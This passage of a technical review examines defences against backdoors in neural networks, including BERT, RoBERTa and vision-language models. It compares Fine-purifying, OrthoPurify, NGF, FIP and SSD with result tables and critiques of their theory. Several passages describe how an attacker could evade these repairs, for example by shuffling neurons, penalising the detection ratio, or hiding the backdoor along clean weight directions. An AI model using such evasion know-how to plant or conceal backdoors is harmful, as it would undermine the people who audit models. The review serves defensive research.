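If the drift follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance proportional to the curvature, the ratio r is a multiple of a squared standard normal variable. It then has a Gamma distribution with shape ½:

- r ~ Γ(½, 2k_C) for a clean parameter
- r ~ Γ(½, 2k_P) for a poisoned parameter

The averages of these distributions are k_C and k_P, and the theory expects k_P to be much larger. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a parameter with ratio r is clean:

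p/(1 − p) = ρ/(1 − ρ) · √(k_P/k_C) · exp(−(r/2)(1/k_C − 1/k_P)).

The first factor is the odds before looking at the parameter. The other two give the relative likelihood of the observed ratio for a clean parameter and a poisoned one.

Suppose that ρ = 0.9, k_C = 1 and k_P = 100. The first two factors are 9 and 10, so the odds are 90 · exp(−0.495r). For a parameter with a pre-trained value of 0.30 and a suspect value of 0.50, the repair gives:

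| Ratio r | Odds of being clean | Probability of being clean | Repaired value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 0.98 | 0.496 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.402 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.301 |

The probability falls below one half when r is just over 9, meaning the parameter drifted about three times as far as is typical for a clean parameter with the same curvature. About 0.3 per cent of clean parameters would drift that far by chance. About 24 per cent of poisoned parameters would drift less than that, and the method would leave them mostly unchanged. If the theory is right, this does little harm, because these parameters moved the least of the poisoned group and account for less than 1 per cent of its total ratio.

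Step 4 always produces a "poisoned" group, even in a network without a backdoor. If every parameter followed the same clean distribution and ρ were 0.9, k_P would be about seven times as large as k_C, and the formula would move about 3 per cent of the parameters at least halfway back to their pre-trained values. A defender therefore can't use Fine-purifying to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

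### Results on BERT and RoBERTa

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on BERT and RoBERTa, two models with similar designs, using four English datasets: AgNews (news stories labeled by topic), IMDB (film reviews), QQP (pairs of questions), and QNLI (questions paired with sentences that may or may not answer them). The trigger was either a rare string such as "FX" or the sentence "I watch this movie." The attacker trained the model for 30,000 steps. The defender then fine-tuned it for 100 steps on eight clean examples per class. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

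Repairs that lose more accuracy can usually remove more of the backdoor, so the comparison held the accuracy loss roughly constant. For each method with an adjustable strength, ρ was raised from zero until the loss in ACC was within 5 points for AgNews and IMDB, or 10 points for QQP and QNLI. This table gives the average ASR (%) over the four datasets. Fine-pruning is an older method that removes some of the weights before fine-tuning.

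| Model and trigger | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Fine-mixing | Fine-purifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 98.65 | 98.60 | 90.48 | 39.75 | 31.82 |
| BERT, sentence | 98.60 | 98.66 | 74.21 | 52.07 | 25.78 |
| RoBERTa, word | 98.92 | 97.46 | 91.17 | 18.12 | 17.56 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 98.98 | 98.92 | 62.53 | 35.97 | 19.20 |

Averaged over the four rows, Fine-purifying cut ASR from 98.79 to 23.60 per cent, while ACC fell from 91.92 to 86.19 per cent. Fine-mixing left ASR at 36.48 per cent, with a slightly lower ACC of 85.50 per cent. Most of Fine-purifying's gain over random mixing came from sentence triggers. With trigger words, Fine-purifying did worse than random mixing in three of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

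The results behind these averages also varied widely between tasks. For BERT with a trigger word, ASR after the repair was 3.30 per cent on AgNews but 60.97 per cent on QQP. Some of the remaining ASR is probably ordinary error, because in a two-class task every mistake on an input outside the target class counts as a successful attack. The repaired BERT model for QNLI had an ACC of 84.43 per cent, so its ASR of 20.50 per cent may be only a little above its normal error rate. Ordinary error can't explain the ASR of 60.97 per cent on QQP, where ACC was 78.29 per cent.

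A defender who can't accept a 5-point loss of accuracy may get much less protection. When BERT could lose at most 1 point on IMDB, the trigger sentence still had an ASR of 94.25 per cent. The trigger word's ASR was 18.50 per cent at this limit but 42.53 per cent at the looser 5-point limit. One would expect the opposite, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs. More clean data helped, with an ASR of about 12 per cent for both triggers at 32 examples per class and the 5-point limit.

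The tests also included three attacks meant to evade the method by changing the weights less or disturbing clean behaviour less. After the repair, their ASR was between 14.67 and 26.96 per cent, compared with 24.71 per cent for the ordinary trigger-word attack. One of the three added an EWC penalty to the attacker's training. If the attacker computes the Fisher scores on clean data, this penalty pushes the backdoor into low-scoring parameters, which should make the ratio δᵢ²/Hᵢ larger and the backdoor easier to find. An attacker who knew the method could penalise the ratio itself, which would be a harder test than any of these three attacks.

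### Does the ratio find the poisoned parameters?

Zhang and colleagues replaced the ratio with simpler scores to see which part of it makes it effective. They also tested how well each score finds poisoned parameters, using an attack that changes only the embedding of the trigger word, so the location of the poisoned parameters was known. The last column shows the share of that embedding's parameters that ranked in the top 1 per cent of the whole model.

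| Score | ASR after repair (%) | Poisoned parameters in top 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, δ²/H | 23.60 | 98.7 |
| Random choice (Fine-mixing) | 36.48 | 1.0 |
| Same probability for every parameter | 35.89 | 1.0 |
| Drift alone, δ² | 38.10 | 95.4 |
| Inverse curvature alone, 1/H | 63.28 | 0.0 |

Neither drift nor inverse curvature works alone. Resetting the parameters that moved furthest was no better than resetting parameters at random, presumably because many of them had moved to learn the task. Resetting those with the lowest curvature on the clean data was much worse. In the embedding test, inverse curvature put none of the poisoned parameters in the top 1 per cent, most likely because every word missing from the clean set has a curvature near zero, and the trigger is one of thousands of such words. Dividing the drift by the curvature solves this problem because the embeddings of unused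 words have hardly moved.

The results support the ratio more than the theory behind it. A defender could reach the same ratio without diffusion theory, by reasoning that large drift marks the parameters that fine-tuning used and low curvature marks those that matter little for clean inputs. One could test the theory directly by fine-tuning a model on clean data only and checking whether squared drift rises in proportion to curvature across its parameters.

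The 98.7 per cent figure comes from an unusually easy case. The trigger word is absent from the clean set, so its embedding has almost no curvature on clean data, and the attack moves that embedding a long way. Ranking by drift alone put 95.4 per cent of these parameters in the top 1 per cent, but using drift alone to repair ordinary backdoors left an ASR of 38.10 per cent. An ordinary attack trains every layer on the poisoned data and can place part of the backdoor in parameters that clean inputs also use. The ratios of those parameters are only slightly raised, as in the invented example above. The top 1 per cent of BERT also contains about a million parameters, far more than the 768 in one embedding, so even a good ranking places many harmless parameters in that group.

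Even for the embedding attack, ASR after the repair averaged 11.49 per cent. Ordinary errors may account for much of that.

### When the original weights are poisoned or missing

Zhang and colleagues state two limits. The first is that the backdoor must have entered during fine-tuning. If it was already in the pre-trained weights, resetting parameters moves the model back towards those backdoored weights. The poisoned pre-training documents that Souly and colleagues studied would create this problem. An attacker can also edit a pre-trained model's weights directly before publishing it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this, BadEdit, which needs only about 15 examples and leaves a backdoor that survives later fine-tuning. Defences for this case, such as the adversarial training in *Patronus* (2025), can't rely on clean pre-trained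 weights.

The second limit is that the fine-tuning must have used gradients, because gradient-free methods such as genetic algorithms don't produce the noise that diffusion theory describes.

The defender may also lack the original model. Ding, Niu and Yi (2025) point out in *MBTSAD* that a published model may have been pruned, given a different architecture or trained to imitate a larger one, so no pre-trained weights match it parameter for parameter. Their repair needs only clean data, but they used 20 per cent of the training set, far more than eight examples per class. They also criticise Fine-mixing and Fine-purifying for losing too much accuracy when clean data are scarce, which is consistent with the loss of almost six points reported above.

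Another model of the same architecture and size can stand in for the original pre-trained model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the original BERT with a version adapted to finance and the original RoBERTa with one adapted to legal text. After Fine-purifying, the average attack success rate fell from 28.80 to 26.54 per cent for BERT and rose from 18.40 to 26.98 per cent for RoBERTa, with almost no change in accuracy. They explain that the differences between versions of a model are nearly at right angles to the directions that matter for the task and the attack. But this describes the weights as a whole, and the method scores each parameter separately, so the estimated drift of a single parameter could still be badly wrong.

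The substitutes' names suggest that both were derived from the original models, which would keep their parameters aligned. Two networks trained independently can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and subtracting one's parameters from the other's would then be meaningless. An attacker could exploit this by shuffling the neurons of a backdoored model before publishing it. This would leave the model's outputs unchanged but make almost every parameter appear to have moved. The defender would have to match up the neurons before using Fine-purifying.

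### Removing directions instead of single parameters

Fine-mixing remains a common baseline. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses it on instruction-tuned language models, keeping half of the suspect weights. More recent work on how suspect weights differ from pre-trained ones looks at directions, which are combinations of parameters that change together. *Watch the Weights* (2025) extracts such directions from the weight changes of backdoored language models. In one model, a single direction from the fourth layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

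Undoing changes along chosen directions can work better than resetting individual parameters. Suppose again that clean outputs depend on θ₁ + θ₂ and the trigger's effect on θ₁ − θ₂. The attacker's fine-tuning moves the parameters (θ₁, θ₂) from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Learning the task contributed (+1, +1) and planting the backdoor contributed (+1, −1), so only θ₁ appears to have moved. If Fine-purifying moves θ₁ back towards 1, it weakens the backdoor and the task equally. Removing only the (+1, −1) part takes both parameters to 2, which eliminates the backdoor and leaves clean outputs unchanged because the sum stays at 4.

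Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, apply this idea to models that describe images and answer questions about them. Their method, OrthoPurify, uses the same materials as Fine-purifying, with 64 clean examples. It treats each weight matrix in four steps:

1. Subtract the pre-trained matrix from the suspect one, and use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions ordered by size, to find the ten main directions of the change.
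2. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on the clean examples for eight steps, and find the ten main directions of that change.
3. Measure the angles between the two sets of directions.
4. Remove the part of the suspect change that lies along directions more than 50 degrees away from the clean ones.

The short training run in step 2 serves the same purpose as curvature in Fine-purifying by showing how the weights would change without poisoned data. Two training steps were enough to identify nearly the same poisoned directions as a comparison with a fully trained clean model. In most measurements, the suspect directions lay within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but a few lay more than 70 degrees away. The overall size of the change was almost the same with and without a backdoor, which fits the poor results from using drift alone in the BERT and RoBERTa tests.

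Yang and colleagues tested two models on two tasks with six attacks. In all 24 combinations, ASR was at least 81.64 per cent before the repair and zero afterwards. Performance on clean inputs usually changed little, but in one case the question-answering score fell from 70.18 to 61.39 per cent. To check whether the choice of directions mattered, they also tried removing the same number of directions at random from the ten main ones. Average ASR was then between 36.9 and 70.7 per cent, depending on the attack.

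The zeros are not directly comparable with the 23.60 per cent for Fine-purifying. Here the attack succeeds only if the model writes "you have been hacked lol", which a clean model would almost never do, whereas a text classifier often picks the target label by mistake. The study compares OrthoPurify with four other repairs, but not with Fine-purifying.

An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can train the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. Yang and colleagues tried this on one model, penalizing any change outside those directions. The defender then had to lower the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees to bring ASR back to zero. When the penalty was heavy enough to hide the backdoor more thoroughly, the backdoor stopped working. Since a real defender wouldn't know whether the attacker had done this, Yang and colleagues recommend using the lowest threshold that preserves performance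 on clean inputs.

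## Fine-tuning with Fisher penalties

Fine-purifying and OrthoPurify need a copy of the network from before the attack. No such copy exists for an image classifier trained from scratch, so the defender has only the suspect weights and the clean set. One research group developed two methods for this situation, Natural Gradient Fine-tuning (NGF) and its successor, Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP). Both fine-tune the network on the clean set and use an EWC penalty to protect normal behaviour. To remove the backdoor, NGF rescales each update by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, while FIP adds a penalty intended to move the network to a flatter part of the loss surface.

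### Natural Gradient Fine-tuning

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, change only the network's last layer, which turns the features from the earlier layers into a score for each class. In their CIFAR-10 network, this layer has 5,120 weights. They minimise

L(θ) + (η/2) ∑ᵢ F̄ᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²,

where L(θ) is the classification loss on the clean set, θ₀ contains the suspect weights, and F̄ᵢ is each weight's Fisher score on the clean set, computed at θ₀. The strength η is 0.1.

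Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a small multiple α of the gradient from the weights. NGF first multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the last layer's full Fisher matrix F, which it recomputes at every step:

θ ← θ − α F⁻¹ × gradient.

Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss most for a given change in the weights. The natural gradient gives the direction that reduces the loss most for a given change in the predictions, so weights that hardly affect predictions on clean inputs can move a long way. Suppose two weights both have a gradient of 0.001, but their Fisher scores are 0.1 and 0.0001, and the Fisher matrix is diagonal. With a learning rate of α = 0.01, ordinary gradient descent moves both weights by 0.00001, while the natural gradient moves the first by 0.0001 and the second by 0.1.

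This rescaling also counteracts the main weakness of plain fine-tuning, which is that the gradients almost vanish once the network fits the clean data. In the earlier example of a classifier with two labels and one parameter, the size of the gradient is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. Dividing it by the two versions of the Fisher gives:

| Probability of the correct label | Gradient | Gradient / true Fisher | Gradient / empirical Fisher |
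|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 1,000 |

NGF uses the labels in the data, so the last column applies to it. Its steps get longer as the network becomes more confident, while plain fine-tuning's steps shrink to almost nothing. The empirical Fisher is an inaccurate measure of curvature, but the error probably helps here because it moves the weights away from their starting values.

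A Fisher matrix averaged over 500 clean examples has a rank of at most 500, so if it has 5,120 rows, it cannot be inverted. The usual solution is to add a small constant to the diagonal, which also limits the otherwise very large steps in directions where the Fisher is close to zero. The published algorithm does not show this constant, although its size could strongly affect the result.

On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, 100 epochs of ordinary gradient descent on the last layer reduced ASR only from 100 to 98.27 per cent. NGF reduced it to 1.86 per cent, while ACC fell from 92.96 to 88.32 per cent. Karim and colleagues also tried four other optimisers on the last layer, and each left ASR above 80 per cent for all six attacks tested.

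They argue that ordinary gradient descent fails because a single layer has many poor local minima in which it gets stuck. This can't be right for the clean loss, because when the earlier layers are fixed, the classification loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so every local minimum is also a global one. Tiny gradients are a better explanation. Ordinary gradient descent did make progress when it ran for 2,500 epochs, reducing ASR to 7.13 per cent for the Blended attack and 0.26 per cent for SIG, though BadNets stayed at 82.34 per cent.

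Over 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, NGF lowered ASR by an average of 95.01 points and ACC by 3.33 points. Plain fine-tuning of all layers lowered ASR by 92.61 points and ACC by 6.03, so NGF's main advantage was in preserving accuracy. The EWC penalty accounts for only part of that advantage. Removing it reduced ACC by about 0.7 points on average over seven attacks and barely changed ASR.

NGF doesn't change the layers that detect the trigger. The repaired network still computes the features the trigger produces, but the new last layer gives them less weight.

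### The three terms of FIP

FIP fine-tunes the whole network instead of one layer. Karim and colleagues define its objective as

L(θ) + η_F Tr(F) + (η_r/2) ∑ᵢ F̄ᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)².

The clean loss L(θ) keeps the network accurate on the clean set. The EWC penalty at the end holds important weights near their original values. The new term is Tr(F), the trace of the Fisher matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. If g is the gradient of the log-probability of an example's label, then

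Tr(F) = ∑ᵢ E[gᵢ²] = E[‖g‖²].

The trace is therefore the average squared length of the gradient over the clean examples. An example with the gradient (0.3, −0.4) contributes 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The trace is low when small changes to the weights hardly affect the probabilities of the correct labels.

The Fisher matrix appears twice in the objective, evaluated at different network weights. F describes the current network and changes at every step, because the trace penalty is meant to shrink it. F̄ describes the suspect network before the repair. The defender computes it once and keeps it fixed as a record of which weights clean behaviour depended on. If the defender recomputed it during the repair, lowering the trace would also weaken the protection of those weights.

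On CIFAR-10, the repair works as follows:

1. Compute F̄ on 500 clean images and store it with the suspect weights.
2. For each batch of clean images, compute the clean loss and the EWC penalty.
3. At every tenth step, also compute Tr(F) and its gradient. This means differentiating an expression that already contains a gradient.
4. Update the network, and continue for 50 epochs.

Karim and colleagues set η_F to 0.001 and η_r to 5. They got most of their results with a faster variant that adjusts only the singular values of each weight matrix, which determine the strength of the matrix's main directions.

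Lowering the trace would not obviously affect a backdoor. The gradient on a clean example is the product of the network's error and the sensitivity of its outputs to the weights, and training can shrink the gradient by reducing either. Reducing the error only makes the network more confident on clean images, which the clean loss already does, so any additional effect on the backdoor must come from reducing the sensitivity.

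The objective also gives no direct reason to change a neuron that responds only to the trigger. The neuron's outgoing weights have Fisher scores of zero, and slightly changing one affects neither the clean loss nor either penalty. If FIP tunes weights individually, it can disable such a neuron only indirectly, by changing other weights so that the trigger no longer activates the neuron or no longer determines the label. The faster variant can change the neuron's weights directly, because adjusting one singular value changes many entries of a matrix at once.

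### Why a flatter network might lose its backdoor

The justification for the trace penalty is a claim about sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around a minimum. Karim and colleagues measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. At an exact minimum with a largest eigenvalue of λ, moving a distance t in that direction raises the loss by about ½λt². A move of 0.1 adds about 2.87 if λ is 573.8, but only about 0.014 if λ is 2.79.

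"Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks" argues that a backdoored network has to fit both clean and poisoned data, and that this leads training to a sharper minimum. Moving the network to a flatter region should then remove the backdoor. Sharpness can be measured by the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, but computing this at every step would take too long, so the method penalises the trace of the Fisher matrix, which is an approximate upper bound on it.

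Karim and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks. The largest eigenvalue was 20.13 in the network without a backdoor and 616.35 in the one with a backdoor planted by the TrojanNet attack. For several attacks, this eigenvalue rose during training as the network learned both the clean task and the backdoor. It also fell when a repair worked. The following results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 combine measurements from the NGF and FIP papers. ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) is a repair that removes neurons.

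| Repair | Largest eigenvalue | ASR (%) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 100 | 92.96 |
| Plain fine-tuning, last layer | 556.1 | 98.27 | 90.17 |
| ANP | 8.42 | 6.87 | 86.92 |
| Plain fine-tuning, all layers | 4.42 | 4.87 | 85.92 |
| FIP | 2.79 | 1.86 | 89.32 |

Networks with lower eigenvalues also had lower ASRs. The association is clear, but it comes from one group's experiments and doesn't show that reducing sharpness removed the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning of all layers lowered the eigenvalue to 4.42 without any penalty on sharpness, so flatness may accompany a successful repair rather than cause it. The FIP network is also much flatter than the network that never had a backdoor, so a clean network doesn't need an eigenvalue as low as 2.79.

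For four attacks, the NGF and FIP papers report identical values for the largest eigenvalue, trace and ASR after the repair. For BadNets, these are 2.79, 16.94 and 1.86, respectively. NGF changes the last layer with natural gradients, while FIP changes all layers with a trace penalty, so twelve exact matches are very unlikely to come from separate measurements and should not be counted as two confirmations.

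### Weaknesses in the argument

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues, so it is at least as large as the largest one if none are negative. Otherwise the bound can fail. With eigenvalues of 10 and −9, for example, the trace is only 1. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at an exact minimum, but a network partway through a repair may not be at one.

Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix removes the negative eigenvalues, but FIP uses the empirical Fisher, which introduces another error. If the network already fits the clean set well, the penalty may be close to zero even though the loss surface is still sharp.

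Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem that the Lipschitz constant of the gradient is larger for triggered images than for clean ones. This constant is the smallest number K such that moving the weights by a distance t never changes the gradient by more than Kt. According to their proof, a small change to the few weights that serve the backdoor switches it off, so the gradient for a triggered image with its true label falls sharply, while the gradient for a clean image barely changes. Since the curvature can never exceed K, they conclude that the backdoored network is sharper.

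This doesn't follow, because K is only an upper bound on sharpness. A network with a bound of 100 could have an actual sharpness of 5, while another with a bound of 20 has a sharpness of 15. K also covers every possible setting of the weights, so it describes the architecture and the data more than the particular weights that training reaches. The proof's premise is doubtful too. Several of the backdoors that Wei and colleagues tested survived fine-tuning, so not every small change switches a backdoor off. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that FIP removes a backdoor.

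The choice of data is a more serious problem. The theorem's loss includes triggered images with their true labels. A backdoored network assigns these images to the attacker's class, so their loss is very high until a repair restores the correct labels. If the eigenvalue measurements used the same images, the eigenvalue's drop from 573.8 to 2.79 would partly be another measure of the drop in ASR.

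The two papers disagree about which images were used to compute the Hessian. The NGF paper states that it used the clean training set, while the FIP paper specifies training images, including triggered ones, with their true labels. Yet both give the same eigenvalues for the unrepaired networks. The FIP paper adds that each CIFAR-10 measurement used a single batch of 200 images. In either case, the trace penalty uses only clean images, so it doesn't directly reduce the curvature in the theorem.

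A low eigenvalue doesn't prove that a network is clean, because sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights. Many image networks, including the PreActResNet18 in these tests, contain batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to a standard size. If a layer feeds directly into this step, multiplying its weights by 15 leaves the network's predictions practically unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by 225. If the direction of highest curvature involved only that layer, its eigenvalue would fall from 573.8 to 2.55 and the backdoor would work as before.

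### Independent measurements of sharpness

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares many attacks and defences, measured sharpness separately on clean and poisoned data. Results varied on poisoned data, but the loss surfaces of attacked networks were usually flat on clean data, which conflicts with the claim that backdoors generally make the clean loss sharp. A later version, *BackdoorBench* (2024), does report one clear exception, a network with a WaNet backdoor whose largest eigenvalue on clean data was 176.2.

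In the benchmark, loss surfaces also became sharper after many defences, especially ANP and ABL, a method that suppresses the backdoor during training. In the FIP paper, ANP instead flattened the loss surface, reducing the eigenvalue for BadNets from 573.8 to 8.42. The two studies may have used different settings, but the contradiction shows that a repair can succeed without flattening the loss surface.

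*BackdoorBench* warns against measuring a repaired network's sharpness on poisoned data. The network is no longer at a minimum for those data, so the Hessian doesn't describe the curvature around one. The same objection applies to the loss in the FIP theorem, which is the loss of an unrepaired network on triggered images with their true labels.

*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) tested a much simpler model, logistic regression on handwritten digits. Poisoning the training data only slightly raised the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights. The increase was much larger for the Hessian with respect to the input image. This makes sense because a trigger is a small change to the input that has a large effect on the output. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the result may not carry over to deep networks.

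The same paper describes earlier work by Hong and colleagues, who planted backdoors by editing the weights directly. These backdoors lacked the sharp curvature, with eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller. An attacker can therefore build a backdoor outside a sharp minimum, and arguments based on sharpness give no reason to expect FIP to remove it.

### Results on image classifiers

Karim and colleagues tested FIP mainly on CIFAR-10, using PreActResNet18 networks and 14 attacks. The poison rate was 10 per cent for most attacks, and 80 per cent for two that leave the labels of the poisoned images unchanged. The defender had 1 per cent of the training data, or 500 clean images.

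The table below gives the average fall in ASR and ACC, in percentage points, on four datasets. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. FT-SAM is the fine-tuning method of Zhu and colleagues, which also favours flat regions.

| Dataset | Attacks | FIP: fall in ASR | FIP: fall in ACC | FT-SAM: fall in ASR | FT-SAM: fall in ACC |
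|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 95.86 | 2.28 | 94.29 | 4.53 |
| GTSRB | 11 | 97.51 | 1.47 | 96.07 | 3.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9 | 96.10 | 3.08 | 93.91 | 5.85 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 95.44 | 2.40 | 94.80 | 4.24 |

The running text of the FIP paper swaps FIP's two CIFAR-10 figures, but its results for the individual attacks confirm the order given above. FIP removed slightly more of the backdoor than FT-SAM on every dataset and lost about half as much accuracy. It did limited damage to networks without a backdoor, reducing ACC from 95.21 to 94.10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 77.06 to 75.51 per cent on ImageNet.

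The hardest backdoor to remove on CIFAR-10 came from the composite attack, whose trigger mixes ordinary features of existing classes. FIP reduced its ASR from 93.20 to 14.60 per cent. No other attack had an ASR above 6.21 per cent after the repair. This fits the expectation that backdoors are harder to remove when they share parameters with normal behaviour.

FIP removed backdoors less completely on other visual tasks. In one attack on networks that label several objects in a picture, the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a car, a person and a truck. On the VOC07 dataset, FIP reduced this attack's ASR from 86.4 to 16.1 per cent, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 19.3 per cent. FIP also reduced ASR from 81.3 to 12.1 per cent for a network that recognises actions in video clips, and from 66.0 to 19.4 per cent for one attack on a classifier of three-dimensional shapes.

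When the attacker anticipated FIP and added a smoothness penalty while training the backdoored network, the backdoor became weaker. FIP still removed most of it, but with a greater loss of accuracy.

The FIP paper's comparison with FT-SAM needs independent confirmation because some of its FT-SAM figures are the same as those the earlier NGF paper gives for a different repair, adversarial weight masking (AWM). The two papers have 13 CIFAR-10 attacks in common. For nine of them, FT-SAM's ACC in the FIP paper matches AWM's ACC in the NGF paper to two decimal places. The ASR reported for FIP is also the same as the ASR reported for NGF on nine of the 13 attacks.

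The backdoors in these tests also seem unusually easy to remove. In the FIP paper, plain fine-tuning with 500 clean images reduced the ASR of the Blended attack from 100 to 4.81 per cent. The same kind of backdoor survived in Wei and colleagues' test, which used five times as many clean images and the same poison rate. Differences in learning rate or original training could explain this, but FIP's strongest results are on networks where plain fine-tuning already removes most of the backdoor's effect. All the single-label image tests also used poison rates of at least 5 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would be a more demanding test, because Min and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning failed at that rate.

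### What each penalty contributes

Karim and colleagues removed each penalty in turn to measure its effect, using the faster variant of FIP against eight CIFAR-10 attacks. The last two columns are averages over all eight attacks.

| Version | BadNets ASR (%) | BadNets ACC (%) | Average ASR (%) | Average ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100 | 92.96 | 99.74 | 91.88 |
| Full FIP | 1.86 | 89.32 | 1.52 | 89.59 |
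| Without the trace penalty | 5.54 | 90.62 | 4.64 | 89.97 |
| Without the EWC penalty | 1.50 | 87.28 | 1.43 | 86.89 |

The trace penalty had a consistent but small effect. Fine-tuning on clean images without it lowered average ASR by about 95 points, and adding it lowered ASR by another three. This again suggests that these backdoors were easy to remove. The penalty might matter more for a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, but these experiments did not include one.

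Even the three extra points don't establish that flatness was the cause. The penalty also keeps pushing the weights when the clean loss has almost stopped changing, and Wei and colleagues found that moving further from the backdoored weights can weaken a backdoor. One could separate the two explanations by comparing FIP with a penalty that moves the weights equally far without lowering the trace. Reporting the largest eigenvalue for each version in the table would also help.

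The EWC penalty worked as intended, raising average ACC by 2.7 points while increasing ASR by less than 0.1 points. ASR could have risen more, because the penalty could have protected weights used for both clean images and the trigger. Either few weights in these networks were used for both, or small changes to those weights were enough to break the backdoor.

### Whether triggered images regain their correct labels

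ASR counts only the triggered images that are classified as the attacker's target, so Karim and colleagues also report the label correction rate, the percentage of triggered images that the repaired network assigns to their true class. The results below are for CIFAR-10, and the averages cover 12 attacks.

| Attack | Plain fine-tuning (%) | FT-SAM (%) | FIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.74 | 85.56 | 86.82 |
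| Blended | 81.38 | 84.49 | 85.61 |
| WaNet | 80.23 | 83.62 | 85.70 |
| SIG | 53.35 | 57.64 | 55.18 |
| Composite | 53.48 | 57.12 | 60.64 |
| Average | 75.97 | 78.20 | 79.35 |

For BadNets, the FIP network correctly classified 86.82 per cent of images carrying the trigger patch, close to its 89.32 per cent accuracy on ordinary images. FIP's average advantage was modest, at 1.2 points over FT-SAM and 3.4 over plain fine-tuning, and FT-SAM did better on three of the 12 attacks.

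ASR can be low even when a network misclassifies many images containing the trigger, as happened with SIG, which adds faint stripes to the whole picture. After FIP, SIG's ASR was only 0.92 per cent, but the network classified just 55.18 per cent of the striped images correctly, so it put about 44 per cent in a wrong class that the attacker hadn't chosen. The stripes may make the pictures harder for any network to recognise, or some of the backdoor's effect may remain without leading to the attacker's label. Testing a network that never had a backdoor on the same striped images would help to distinguish these possibilities.

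## Shrinking parameters when some poisoned examples are known

NGF and FIP use only clean data, so they can't determine whether a weight with a low Fisher score serves the backdoor or does nothing. A defender who also has some poisoned examples can compute Fisher scores on those too. A weight that detects the trigger scores high on poisoned examples and low on clean ones, while a weight that does nothing scores low on both.

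A developer might find poisoned examples by checking a random sample of the training data. A defender might instead create them by reconstructing the trigger from the network and pasting it onto clean images. The second approach also provides each triggered image's correct label, which the attacker has overwritten in the poisoned training data.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced SSD, a method that compares the two scores and shrinks weights based on the comparison. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup designed it for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain training data had never been used. They were mainly concerned with privacy, and they tested SSD on forgetting whole classes and random images, not on backdoors.

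The data to remove are called the forget set. In a backdoor repair, this contains the poisoned examples that the defender has identified. SSD has four steps:

1. Compute the diagonal Fisher score of every parameter on a large set of reference data. Call this F_ref.
2. Compute the same scores on the forget set. Call these F_forget.
3. Select each parameter for which F_forget is greater than α · F_ref.
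4. Multiply each selected parameter by β = min(λ · F_ref / F_forget, 1), and leave the others unchanged.

The threshold α determines which parameters change, and λ determines how much they shrink. Suppose that a weight scores 2.0 on the forget set and 0.05 on the reference data, with α = 10 and λ = 1. SSD selects it because 2.0 is greater than 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and multiplies it by 0.05/2.0 = 0.025. A weight of 0.40 becomes 0.01. Here are three weights with the same forget score:

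| F_forget | F_ref | Ratio | Selected? | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 40 | yes | 0.025 |
| 2.0 | 0.19 | 10.5 | yes | 0.095 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 9.5 | no | 1 |

Foster and colleagues introduced the factor β because setting every selected weight to zero would treat a weight just above the threshold the same as one far above it. But with these settings, the factor still drops abruptly from 1 to 0.1 at the threshold. The drop disappears only if λ is at least α.

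Raw Fisher scores depend on the scale of the weights. The ratio avoids this problem because rescaling changes both of a weight's scores by the same factor.

SSD doesn't solve the problem of weights that the network uses for both clean inputs and the trigger. These weights also have high scores on the reference data, so their ratios are low and SSD usually doesn't change them. If SSD does select one, it moves the weight towards zero, which is safe only if the weight matters little for clean inputs. Fine-purifying instead moves the weight towards its pre-trained value.

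The scores are also unreliable. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) gives the SSD score as the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, which uses the labels in the data, including the attacker's labels for poisoned examples. A backdoored network confidently predicts both the attacker's labels and the correct labels of clean examples, so the scores for both kinds of example can be close to zero. A slight error in F_ref can then change their ratio greatly.

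### Undetected poison in the reference data

SSD's reference data are normally the whole training set, including the examples to be forgotten. Foster and colleagues use the full set so that they can compute F_ref once, discard the data and reuse the scores for later deletion requests. They argue that leaving the forget set in makes almost no difference if it is small.

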